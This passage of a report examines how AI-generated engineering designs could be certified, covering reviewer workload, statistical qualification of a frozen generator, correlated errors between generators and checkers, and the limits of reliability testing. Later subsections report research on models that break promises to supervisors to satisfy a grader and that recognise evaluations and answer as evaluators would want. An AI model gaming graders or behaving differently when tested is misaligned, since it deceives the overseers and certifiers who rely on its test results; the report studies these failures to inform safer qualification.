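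Professional engineers also have a personal duty. In the United States, state laws require a licensed engineer to be in "responsible charge" of certain work, such as the design of a bridge or a public building. The model law on which many states base their rules defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this to mean that an engineer must take part in the design as it develops, and that reviewing finished drawings without having been involved does not meet the requirement.

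The NSPE's interpretation is more demanding than the test for software tools, which allows an output from any source if someone verifies it properly. An engineer who asks an AI generator for a complete bridge design and then checks it thoroughly might have a safe design but still not meet the NSPE's interpretation. The engineer would also have to make the main decisions, such as the type of structure, the loads and the safety margins, and direct the generator's work on the rest.

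In 2024, the NSPE's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who had used AI to help draft a report and design documents, and had reviewed the designs only superficially. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not consider the use of AI drafting tools unethical in itself.

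The duty does not apply to many of the people who design aircraft and medical devices, because most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from needing a licence. In aviation, unit members, compliance verification engineers and other authorised staff have a comparable role, but their signatures are useful only if they have time to understand what they are signing.

### Can reviewers keep up?

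The ordinary rules depend on people checking designs, and AI generators can produce designs much faster than people can check them. Suppose a careful reviewer covers 150 lines of code an hour and a team writes 3,000 lines a week, which take 20 hours to review. If an AI generator raises the output to 30,000 lines, the review takes 200 hours, which is full-time work for five people. A single reviewer who still has only 20 hours a week must either leave most of the code unread or read it ten times as fast.

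The best evidence on such a change comes from ordinary commercial software. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) completed per developer roughly doubled, and the share of changes later reversed did not rise.

That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about safety-critical code. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. A valve function that works at 50% and 100% but lets an 83% command through could stay in use for years. The company also did not have to show an authority that each change met its requirements, so its reviewers could accept risks that an aircraft manufacturer could not.

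In one period the researchers examined, pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7, while spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending figure excludes the time people spent on engineering and review. The researchers found that AI adoption explained only part of the increase in output.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined whether anyone reviewed changes to public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests without visible AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with visible AI use. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people caused most of it.

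A certified project could not skip these reviews, because its records must show that each one took place. The greater danger in such a project is that reviewers sign after a quick look. An auditor can easily count the signatures but would find it much harder to judge how carefully each reviewer worked. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks authorities to consider whether the expected human role is realistic.

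AI may also help with the checking. The FAA points out that no single person can read and remember a modern aircraft's whole design, and wants research on AI that looks for gaps across all the compliance documents. Evans writes in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* that some FAA staff already use AI to review drone waiver applications, which companies also draft with AI. An AI reviewer could find many errors before a person sees the document. But if the organisation relies on it instead of a human check, EASA's recommendation would require evidence that the AI reviewer is good enough.

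An approved design organisation could limit the AI-generated work it accepts to what its checkers can review properly. It could cap the amount assigned to each reviewer and plant known errors in some documents to measure how many the reviewers find. If they found only 12 of 20 planted errors, the organisation would have good reason to accept work more slowly, even if every review record was complete.

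## Could an AI generator be qualified as a process?

If an AI generator produces designs faster than reviewers can check them, a company may want to check each one less thoroughly once the generator has proved reliable. Manufacturers of 3D-printed parts already rely on earlier tests for properties they can't test in the parts that will fly. A company could similarly examine several hundred of a generator's designs in full, freeze the generator, and accept its later designs after a lighter check.

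Aviation authorities do not appear to have published a procedure for qualifying an AI generator as a process. EASA recommends qualifying an AI tool if people rely on its output without full verification, but has not explained how. According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, the scope of the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) concludes that an AI tool cannot earn certification credit without human involvement until the qualification standard changes.

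The nearest published proposal is in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), which describes several ways to accept AI-produced engineering work. One is a statistical gate, a rule for accepting designs whose error rate engineers have measured on a sample. Tan has not yet used the gate on real work. A fuller scheme modelled on printing is so far only an argument by analogy.

### The strongest version of the proposal

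The scheme would have five steps:

1. The company defines a family of designs, such as solid metal brackets within a certain range of sizes and loads, and requires every request to use the same form.
2. It fixes the generator. This includes the model's weights, its instructions, its software tools and its sampling settings, which control how much chance affects its output.
3. It draws several hundred requests at random from the family. Engineers examine each resulting design as thoroughly as they would examine a design for flight.
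4. If the results are good enough, the company freezes the generator. Every later design gets an automatic check, and engineers examine only a sample in full.
5. The company regularly gives the generator test tasks with known answers, and stops accepting its designs if the scores fall too far.

According to ELISA's slides, AI results are probabilistic, which fits badly with the predictability expected in tool qualification. But printed metal also varies from build to build, and manufacturers use statistics to qualify it. In some ways a generator is easier to study than a printer. Its weights do not degrade as a laser's optics do, and generating another test design may take minutes or hours, rather than the days needed to print a test part. Engineers can also examine a design completely without destroying it.

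NASA expects a manufacturer to finish developing a printing process before qualifying it, and treats qualification as confirmation that the process is mature and stable. Engineers would likewise have to stop adjusting the generator's instructions before they draw the test requests. If they keep rewording the instructions until the generator passes one set of requests, they learn little about how it will handle others.

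For Class A and B parts, NASA also accepts outside test data only if they come from fundamentally the same process and include traceable records and the actual test results. By that reasoning, a model developer's published benchmark score would not help qualify a bracket generator, because the benchmark's tasks, instructions and tools probably differed from the generator's.

### How closely the elements match

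The table compares printed-part qualification with its AI counterparts. The ratings are judgements, since no standard makes this comparison. The reference distribution is NASA's statistical model of past witness results. The manufacturer uses this model to set limits for new results.

| Printed parts | AI generator | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder | Requirements and prompts | Partial | A form can fix the fields and units, but every request is different |
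| Key process variables | Model weights, instructions, sampling settings and tools | Partial | A company can record them all, but can't test the effect of each weight |
| Frozen process | Pinned configuration | Close | The company can keep an exact copy if it holds the model itself |
| Witness specimens | Test tasks with known answers | Partial | They can reveal a change in the generator, but not a mistake in one design |
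| Reference distribution | Past scores on test tasks | Partial | Scores are comparable only while the tasks stay equally hard |
| Inspection | Checks on each output | Close | Engineers can examine the whole design, but need correct requirements |
| Design value | Upper limit on the share of faulty designs | Missing | The limit does not tell an engineer how strong the next design is |

The concept of key process variables carries over only partly to an AI generator, because many of the AI settings have no natural tolerance. A manufacturer can vary laser power by a few per cent and measure the effect on the metal, but there is no equivalent for a sentence in the AI's instructions, so the company would have to freeze the text word for word.

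Witness specimens are made in the same build as the part, so they share its powder, its laser and any problem that affects the whole build. A test task has only the generator in common with the real design task, so a model that misreads the load on one bracket may still solve every test task correctly. A model might also recognise a test task and handle it differently from real work.

Test tasks would still help to detect large changes. Imagine that a company draws 100 tasks at random each month from a large collection, and that the generator usually solves 94% of them. The standard deviation of the monthly score is

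√(100 × 0.94 × 0.06) ≈ 2.4 tasks.

With a limit three standard deviations below the average, at about 87, the company would investigate any score of 86 or less. If a model update cut the true success rate to 50%, the company would notice in the first month. If the rate fell to 90%, each monthly test would have only about a 12% chance of revealing the drop.

Qualifying a generator produces no real counterpart to a material's design values. An engineer can use a strength of 906 MPa to calculate whether a particular bracket will hold, and can thicken the bracket if it won't. A fault rate below 1% doesn't help with that calculation, because a faulty bracket might be slightly too weak or might hold only half the load it should. The company could measure the spare strength of every sampled design and calculate a lower bound for the family. But if its analysis is reliable enough for that, it can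 usually run the analysis on every new design instead.

NASA's treatment of self-adjusting printers also complicates the analogy. The stent-designing model changed the shape in response to its own simulations, much as a self-adjusting printer responds to its sensors. Applying NASA's part-by-part rule for such printers to an AI generator would mean verifying each design directly. A supporter of process qualification could reply that NASA has only excluded adaptive processes from its current standard, and that a different standard could cover the algorithm as well.

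### What 299 good designs would show

The statistics are simple if each sampled design either has a serious fault or does not. Let p be the share of faulty designs that the generator produces for the family. The chance that 299 independently sampled designs contain no serious fault is

(1 − p)²⁹⁹.

If 1% of the generator's designs had a serious fault, the chance of finding none in a sample of 299 would be just under 5%, by the same calculation used for strength bounds. A sample of 299 designs without a serious fault therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten faulty designs per thousand on average.

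Stricter limits require larger samples. Tan calculates that engineers would need 2,995 designs without a fault to show a fault rate below one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the sample size is three divided by the limit. If a full examination takes four hours, 299 designs take about 1,200 hours and 2,995 take about 12,000, which is more than six years of work for one engineer.

A good generator can also fail the test by bad luck. If it makes one faulty design in a thousand, a sample of 299 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. A plan that allows one serious fault needs 473 designs to support the same conclusion, and the company has to choose that plan before it starts testing. If engineers reword the instructions to prevent the fault they found, they have changed the generator and need a new sample.

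The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The designs are independent.** Ten small variations on one bracket provide much less evidence than ten brackets drawn at random.
- **Later requests resemble the sample.** A generator that the company tested mostly on light loads may do worse on heavy ones.
- **Engineers find every serious fault.** If they would notice only half of the faults, a clean sample of 299 shows a true rate below 2%, not 1%.

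Even a properly drawn sample can miss a consistent weakness. Suppose one request in 200 asks for a bracket near a hot pipe, and the generator always gets these wrong. A sample of 299 has about a 22% chance of including none of these requests. The overall fault rate would be below 1%, but every engineer who needed a bracket near a hot pipe would receive a faulty one.

Only designs that pass an automatic screening count toward Tan's gate. If the screening accepts 80% of designs, engineers need about 374 to end up with 299. Tan also requires the gate to accept a minimum share of designs, because otherwise a company could meet any error limit with a gate that accepts almost nothing.

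A 1% fault rate might be acceptable if the generator is only one layer of protection. If a later check catches 90% of the faulty designs, about one design in a thousand would still be faulty. The company would have to measure that catch rate on the kinds of mistakes the generator makes, since a check that catches misplaced holes may miss a wrong load.

How the generator compares with people matters too. Tan derives a minimum for the improvement that a company gains by using a gated generator:

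improvement ≥ a × (h − g − r).

Here a is the share of designs that the gate accepts, and h is how often the existing process would get those same designs wrong. The share of accepted designs that violate the written specification is g, and r is the share that meet the specification but not the real requirement. If a is 80%, h is 3%, g is 1% and r is 0.5%, the company gains at least

0.8 × (3% − 1% − 0.5%) = 1.2 percentage points.

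The result changes if the gate accepts only easy designs. If people get just 1% of those wrong, the formula gives −0.4 points and no longer shows that the generator is at least as good. The formula also assumes that whoever handles the rejected designs does as well as the existing process would have. A company that has never measured its own engineers' error rate can't use the formula.

### Why this is not a rate per flight hour

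A limit on faulty designs is not comparable with the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because the limit counts designs rather than hours of operation.

To see the difference, imagine 1,000 bracket designs, of which ten are faulty. Each faulty bracket breaks about once in a million flight hours, and the others never break. The average over all the designs is

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

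But an aeroplane with one of the ten faulty designs faces a risk of one in a million per hour from that bracket, 100 times the average. The company also can't do this calculation from its 299 samples, because they don't show how quickly a faulty bracket would break. A rib that is too thin might fail on the first hard landing or outlast the aircraft.

Flight hours do not provide much evidence about the generator either. If one of its bracket designs accumulates ten million flight hours without trouble, engineers learn a lot about that design, but it is still only one entry in the generator's record.

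### Why narrow design families are the best case

Process qualification would work best for a family of similar parts. For example, a company might limit its generator to solid L-shaped brackets printed in one alloy by a qualified process. The request form could have eight numbers, each with a permitted range, including the rib thickness, the load and its direction, and the highest temperature.

The form removes much of the ambiguity of ordinary English, and a simple program can reject any request outside the ranges before it reaches the generator. That protects against use in untested conditions, which led to the failures of the Ariane software and the plastic air-intake elbow. With these limits, the company can also draw requests at random, preferably in the proportions its engineers will need.

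It can also test the edges of the family, much as manufacturers test the extremes of key process variables. Setting each of eight numbers to its lowest or highest permitted value gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The tests would also have to include some ordinary requests, because a model that handles both extremes correctly may still make a mistake between them.

By contrast, a request to design the lightest safe mount for an oxygen tank does not specify loads, and the answer could be a bracket, a strap or a frame. Nobody can list all such requests and sample them at random. Even 299 good designs from earlier projects would not be a random sample, so the 1% limit would not apply to the next project. Tan also rules out a statistical gate for one-off designs.

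However, a family that is narrow enough to qualify may not need an AI generator. An engineer could write an ordinary program that calculates the bracket's dimensions from the eight numbers and qualify it like a conventional code generator. The first step in Tan's procedure is to determine whether an established tool already does the job and whether AI would add anything. If AI is worth using, the preferred option is a program that reliably checks every output, with a statistical gate used only if no such program is available.

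That leaves work that recurs often but takes a lot of time or expertise to check properly, such as designs that need a long fatigue test or a specialist's review. Tan's own example is AI-written summaries of standard inspection records. Engineers would check a sample in full and use the results to set the gate, which would send doubtful summaries to a person.

### When the generator would need requalification

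Tan requires engineers to measure the error rate again after any material change in the generator version or in the requests it receives. A scheme closer to NASA's would add more triggers:

- A change to the instructions, sampling settings or tools.
- A change to the hardware or software that runs the model.
- Test scores below the agreed limit.
- A serious fault in a design that the company has already accepted.

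The amount of new evidence needed could depend on what changed. After an update to the CAD program, for example, the company could repeat its 299 requests with the same random choices. If 280 designs were identical to the earlier ones, engineers would need to examine only the other 19. Retraining might change almost every design, so repeating the requests would then save little work.

NASA's rules for related machines could also apply to related generators. Under those rules, a second printer can qualify with fewer tests because it resembles the first. It keeps its qualification if the first printer goes out of service, but it needs further checks if engineers discover a fundamental flaw in the process the two printers share. Similarly, a company that adapted one AI model into two generators, one for brackets and one for pipe clamps, should re-examine both if it finds a flaw in the original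 model.

Freezing a generator is easiest if the company has its own copy of the model. The company can then record a cryptographic hash of the weights and use the same computers and software each time. The weights could stay secret, like the settings in a machine maker's parameter file.

Many AI models run only on the supplier's computers. A customer may be able to request a named version but can't inspect everything that runs behind it, and the supplier can update or retire the model. For example, the interface did not let Tan enforce the "High" reasoning-effort setting that one test plan called for. This did not matter for that test, because a separate program checked the output. But in a statistical scheme, engineers could not be sure that the generator they had sampled was the same one they later used.

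*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that repeating the qualification for each new version would be slow and expensive. If a supplier replaced its model every six months and each sample took 1,200 hours to examine, the company would spend 2,400 hours a year on requalification. Keeping the old model avoids this work, but the company may then have good evidence about a generator that is worse than the latest one.

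Retiring a model would not affect the approval of existing brackets, because the generator is not part of their design, but it would make a later investigation harder. When Pratt & Whitney found contaminated powder, it used production records to identify the affected parts. A company that found a serious fault in one AI-generated bracket would similarly want to know which requests produce the same fault. It could run more requests on a frozen copy of the model, but without one it would have to search its saved designs. The company could therefore insist that the supplier keep the version available for many years or leave a copy with a third party.

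### What the pilots have shown

Tan also tested the wider framework on a structural analysis of an aluminium wing spar, the beam that carries most of a wing's load. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, wrote a program that drew a segment of the spar. A separate checking program, which the model had not seen, measured the result. Tan had first tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of a correct design, and the checker made the expected decision each time.

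The model's first attempt passed all 23 checks, but Tan acknowledges that a single success is no evidence of the generator's reliability. One good design out of one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fault rate is below 95%. The assurance came from the checks on that design, which covered only its geometry. Tan had to use engineering judgement for the stress results because some of them kept changing as the simulation became more detailed.

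Another pilot obtained outside approval. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model worked with conventional engineering programs to design a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The programs calculated stresses, movement and fatigue. When a calculation failed or its result exceeded a limit, the system chose a correction and tried again. The final design used 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a comparable foundation designed by people.

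The China Classification Society, which assesses ships and offshore structures, granted the design approval in principle after three rounds of questions and some refinements. The approval covers only the concept, and people still have to do the detailed design and plan the construction.

The system also used an automated reviewer, which scored each design out of 100. A design needed at least 85 to be submitted. Yu and colleagues calibrated the reviewer on 11 existing projects and compared its scores with a second set based on classification rules. The rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 would mean that both sets ranked the projects in the same order. Yu and colleagues conclude that the threshold faithfully predicts professional regulatory judgement.

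One approval is too little evidence for that conclusion. The researchers submitted a single design, which had scored 91, so it is unclear whether the society would have rejected one that scored below 85. Capacity, steel use and cost make up 70% of the score, so it mostly measures economy. The evidence that the foundation is safe comes from the engineering calculations and the society's review, both forms of direct verification.

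Yu and colleagues recommend that anyone preparing a regulatory submission repeat the design process with different random choices, freeze the tool definitions and fix the software versions. These are sensible first steps towards a frozen process. But repeating the same request would show only how consistently the system designs this one foundation. To estimate the system's fault rate for floating foundations in general, the researchers would need to sample different turbines, sites and sea conditions.

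## Where does process qualification break down for AI generators?

Even a carefully measured fault rate predicts the quality of an AI generator's next design less reliably than a printer's test results predict the quality of its next bracket. There are six main reasons, some of which have troubled human designers for decades.

### Consistent output can be consistently wrong

Low scatter in tests of printed metal can raise the design value, but low scatter in an AI generator's output has no such benefit. Suppose a company requests the same bracket ten times and gets ten nearly identical shapes, all with the same sharp inside corner. The shapes agree because they come from the same model, so their agreement is no evidence that the corner is safe. If the company approves one of them, every copy it prints will have that corner.

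*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in software by collecting several programs from each of 12 language models for each of 224 programming problems. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, C++ programs from the same model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. Programs from the same model also tended to fail the same tests, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

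In simulated majority votes, a group of programs passed a test if most of its members did. Groups of five programs from one model achieved only about a quarter of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent. Most of the 12 models were small or old, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current models.

An engineer who finds the sharp corner can remove it from every later copy. Repeating the same request is a poor way to look for it, and ten different requests would reveal more.

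### The next request may be unlike the tests

The properties of printed metal usually change gradually with the machine's settings. If the metal is sound at laser powers of 280 and 320 watts, engineers have good reason to expect sound metal at 300. A digital system's output, by contrast, can change abruptly after a small change in its input, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They also found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs or two development projects are. They asked, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system. A company whose generator has designed 299 good brackets would face the same problem if it wanted a pipe clamp next.

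Recent experiments have found that AI models can do worse when a familiar task changes slightly. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the wording and numbers in engineering problems, and even strong models did worse on the changed versions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI coding agents fixed faults in existing software before and after the surrounding code was rewritten in ways that did not change what it did, such as renaming variables or swapping the two branches of a decision. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 set-ups.

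These average drops in coding success are small, but Mahmud and colleagues found that a few tasks accounted for most of the effect. A small average drop can therefore hide a consistent weakness, as with the brackets near a hot pipe. The results also depended on the software around the model. One model was among the least affected with one set of tools and the most affected with another, so evidence about a model may not apply to a generator that uses it with different tools.

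*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing individual words in coding prompts made performance collapse almost completely. The models copied the altered words into their programs, a mistake few human programmers would make, and the programs then would not run.

AI generators have even more difficulty with completely unfamiliar work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested language models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but none solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure programming languages. The models could not use the full range of tools that coding agents normally have.

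*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up three months later, tested six agents that could edit files and run their programs before submitting them. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the obscure languages. It often wrote a Python program to generate the unfamiliar code instead of writing that code directly. When the researchers banned this method, its score in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29.

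The follow-up shows that a generator with the right tools can cope with unfamiliar work. It also shows that a test on familiar work can reveal little about this ability. All six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on a standard benchmark of faults in Python projects. GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%, yet Kimi K2.5 solved only 11% of the problems in the obscure languages. Newer models would probably do better, but a company would still have to test them on work like its own.

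The company can also reject any request outside the ranges it has tested, as it would for a narrow family of brackets. This works only for conditions that appear on the request form. If the form has no field for salt spray, a request for a bracket that will be used near the sea will look like any other.

### A generator can meet the wrong requirement exactly

If the requirements for a bracket don't mention salt water, the generator might choose an alloy that corrodes in it, and the bracket would still meet every stated requirement. A 3D printer also reproduces the errors in a drawing, but nobody relies on a printer to catch them. Companies do rely on designers to question specifications, at least informally. For example, an engineer who knows that the pipe behind a valve can handle only 60% of full flow may ask why the specification allows 80%.

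Test tasks with known answers will not reveal this weakness if the answers depend on the same wrong assumption. A generator that always implements the 80% limit would get full marks.

Ambiguous requirements cause similar trouble. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The specification did not make clear which of two methods to use for measuring an angle. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes disagreed because the specification required programs to treat nearly equal numbers as equal. Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the researchers' reference program and failed in borderline cases.

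The specification came from an experiment with human programmers that Knight and Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The programmers could ask questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the researchers sent the answer to everyone.

A company could also instruct its generator to ask questions or list its assumptions before it starts. To find out whether this works, the company would have to put deliberate mistakes in some test requests and count how often the generator flags them. Tests by Zhou and colleagues in 2025 included 43 open-ended problems with incomplete information and conflicting goals, on which the models scored well below human experts. AI has improved a lot since then, and a model can compare a requirement with far more documents than an engineer has time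 to read, but it still can't check the requirement against facts that nobody wrote down.

### Generators and checkers can make the same mistakes

Suppose that 2% of a generator's designs are faulty, and that a checker then misses 5% of the faults. The share of faulty designs that escape is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%,

or one design in 1,000. But the 5% figure may come from a test with faults that engineers planted. If the checker misses half of the faults that this particular generator makes, the share becomes

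0.02 × 0.5 = 1%,

or ten designs in 1,000. Neither the generator nor the checker has become worse at its job. The company had simply measured the checker on the wrong faults.

Measuring how often the checker misses the generator's own faults takes a lot of work. The checker would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them. At a fault rate of 2%, engineers would need to examine about 2,950 designs in full to find 59 faults.

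Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same missile program without discussing it with the others. After every program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on one million more. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

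About half of the faults involved more than one program. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The student with the most experience of similar software wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

One explanation for such results, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, which can make programs fail together even if their programmers never meet. If a tenth of all inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones, then each program fails on 1% of all inputs. An engineer who assumed the two programs failed independently would expect both to fail on 0.01% of all inputs. But if their failures are independent only within the hard inputs, both fail on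 1% of those, which is 0.1% of all inputs and ten times the expected rate.

Some supporters of writing several versions of a program criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating how it was done. Ron and colleagues have since given a better answer by repeating the experiment with AI. They combined 23 models with different agent software and programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Of these, 27 also passed all of the next million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

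Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Several AI agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three points has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, and an AI checker that made the same mistake would approve the program.

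Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, which cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a simulation, where majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped even more on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, where engineers often most need a second opinion.

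Majority voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one. Legal questions are very different from bracket design, so these numbers may not carry over.

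It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a company would have to test its own combination of generator and checker.

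The company could instead use a checker that works differently, such as a stress-analysis program or, for code, a mathematical proof. This removes many of the shared errors, but not a wrong load that the generator supplies to both the design and the analysis.

### Optimisation can exploit gaps in a test

A checker that works well on ordinary designs may do badly on designs optimised to pass it. Suppose a simulator predicts the strength of 99% of possible bracket shapes correctly but overstates the strength of the other 1% by 30%. An engineer who picks a shape at random has a 1% chance of picking an overrated one. Among 1,000 shapes simulated by an AI generator, about ten will be overrated. If the generator keeps the shape with the highest predicted strength, it will almost certainly keep an overrated one, unless the real strengths differ by more than 30%.

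Training can have a similar effect on the model itself. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may learn to do what the developers wanted or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

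In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

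| Stage of training | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader mattered much more late in training. In another case, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden grading program checked for it. The models tested were versions of o3 without safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, so the figures do not show how often released models behave this way.

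A generator that has learned to satisfy an automatic check may still fail requirements that the check leaves out. For example, the check on a bracket might cover its weight and highest stress, but not whether a mechanic can reach the bolts. The generator could then have an excellent record of passing the check and still produce brackets that nobody can install.

One remedy is to keep a second check that the generator never sees, as the stent researchers did when they tested an earlier design in a separate simulation. The second check loses some of its value each time the company rejects a design and lets the generator try again. Suppose the check misses 5% of faulty designs, and the generator submits 20 faulty versions one after another. If the check has an independent 5% chance of missing the fault each time, the chance that at least one version passes is

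1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The company should therefore count failed attempts as well as successes. It could also limit the number of attempts, or ask an engineer to find out why the first version failed before allowing another.

### Models can recognise a test

Powder melts the same way in a witness specimen as in a flight part, but a language model might detect clues that a request is a test and respond differently than it would in real work. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified an evaluation as a test and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators would want. A company can reduce this risk by taking its test tasks from real requests and mixing them with current work. A fixed form with eight numbers would also help because it leaves little room for clues.

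### Which of these problems are new?

Human designers have all six problems to some extent, but the problems can be worse or harder to manage with AI.

| Problem | In human designers | What changes with an AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in every copy | Common | Many companies may use the same model, so similar faults could appear in unrelated products |
| Unfamiliar work | Common | Past results are a poorer guide, and small changes in wording can matter |
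| Wrong requirements | Common | The generator may lack the background knowledge that would lead an engineer to object |
| Shared errors | Common | A company may use the same model to design and to check |
| Exploiting a test | Occasional | Training and automated search can try far more possibilities |
| Recognising a test | Common | Conventional design tools do not have this problem |

The problems in the last two rows are the newest to tool qualification. An ordinary shape-optimisation program can exploit a faulty simulator, but it has not learned to please graders in general, and it does not check whether it is being tested. A qualification scheme for conventional tools therefore does not need to hide its tests from the tool.

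People and AI may also share blind spots. Geometry caused many of the shared faults among both the students and the AI agents. A human reviewer is usually more independent of an AI generator than a second copy of the same model, but may still miss a mistake because the problem is difficult.

### Why more testing is not enough

Engineers might try to avoid all these problems by ignoring how the generator works and simply running its program until they trust it. For modest targets this is reasonable. For a failure rate of one in a billion hours it is hopeless. If a program fails at a constant rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is

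e^(−T × 10⁻⁹).

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this, engineers need a T that makes the chance no more than 5%. This gives the earlier figure of about three billion hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous running on one unit or 340 years on 1,000 units.

Two papers from 1993 reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an engineer with no other evidence, a billion hours of testing without a failure gives only even odds of another billion without one.

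Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total test time was about 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. Each further improvement took proportionally more testing.

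Faster testing helps some programs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program which receives one input a day could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second would still need 1.14 million years at that speed. Computers are much faster now, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers could simulate far more operation than before, but added that the main doubts then shift to the simulated environment and the method for judging whether each answer is right. A billion simulated hours of valve commands would not test whether the pipe could handle 80% if the simulator was also built on the assumption that it could.

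According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

A company might hope that its generator's record could make up for the missing hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for human development methods. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and an engineer has no other evidence about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is

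(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After 299 successes, the estimated chance that the next program will succeed is 300 ÷ 301, which leaves about a 1 in 300 chance that it will fall short. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the next project is like the others. A program with a one-in-a-billion target counts as a success only if it is actually that reliable, so the company would need three billion hours of testing to confirm the first of the 299 alone.

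## How far can AI-generated code be verified directly?

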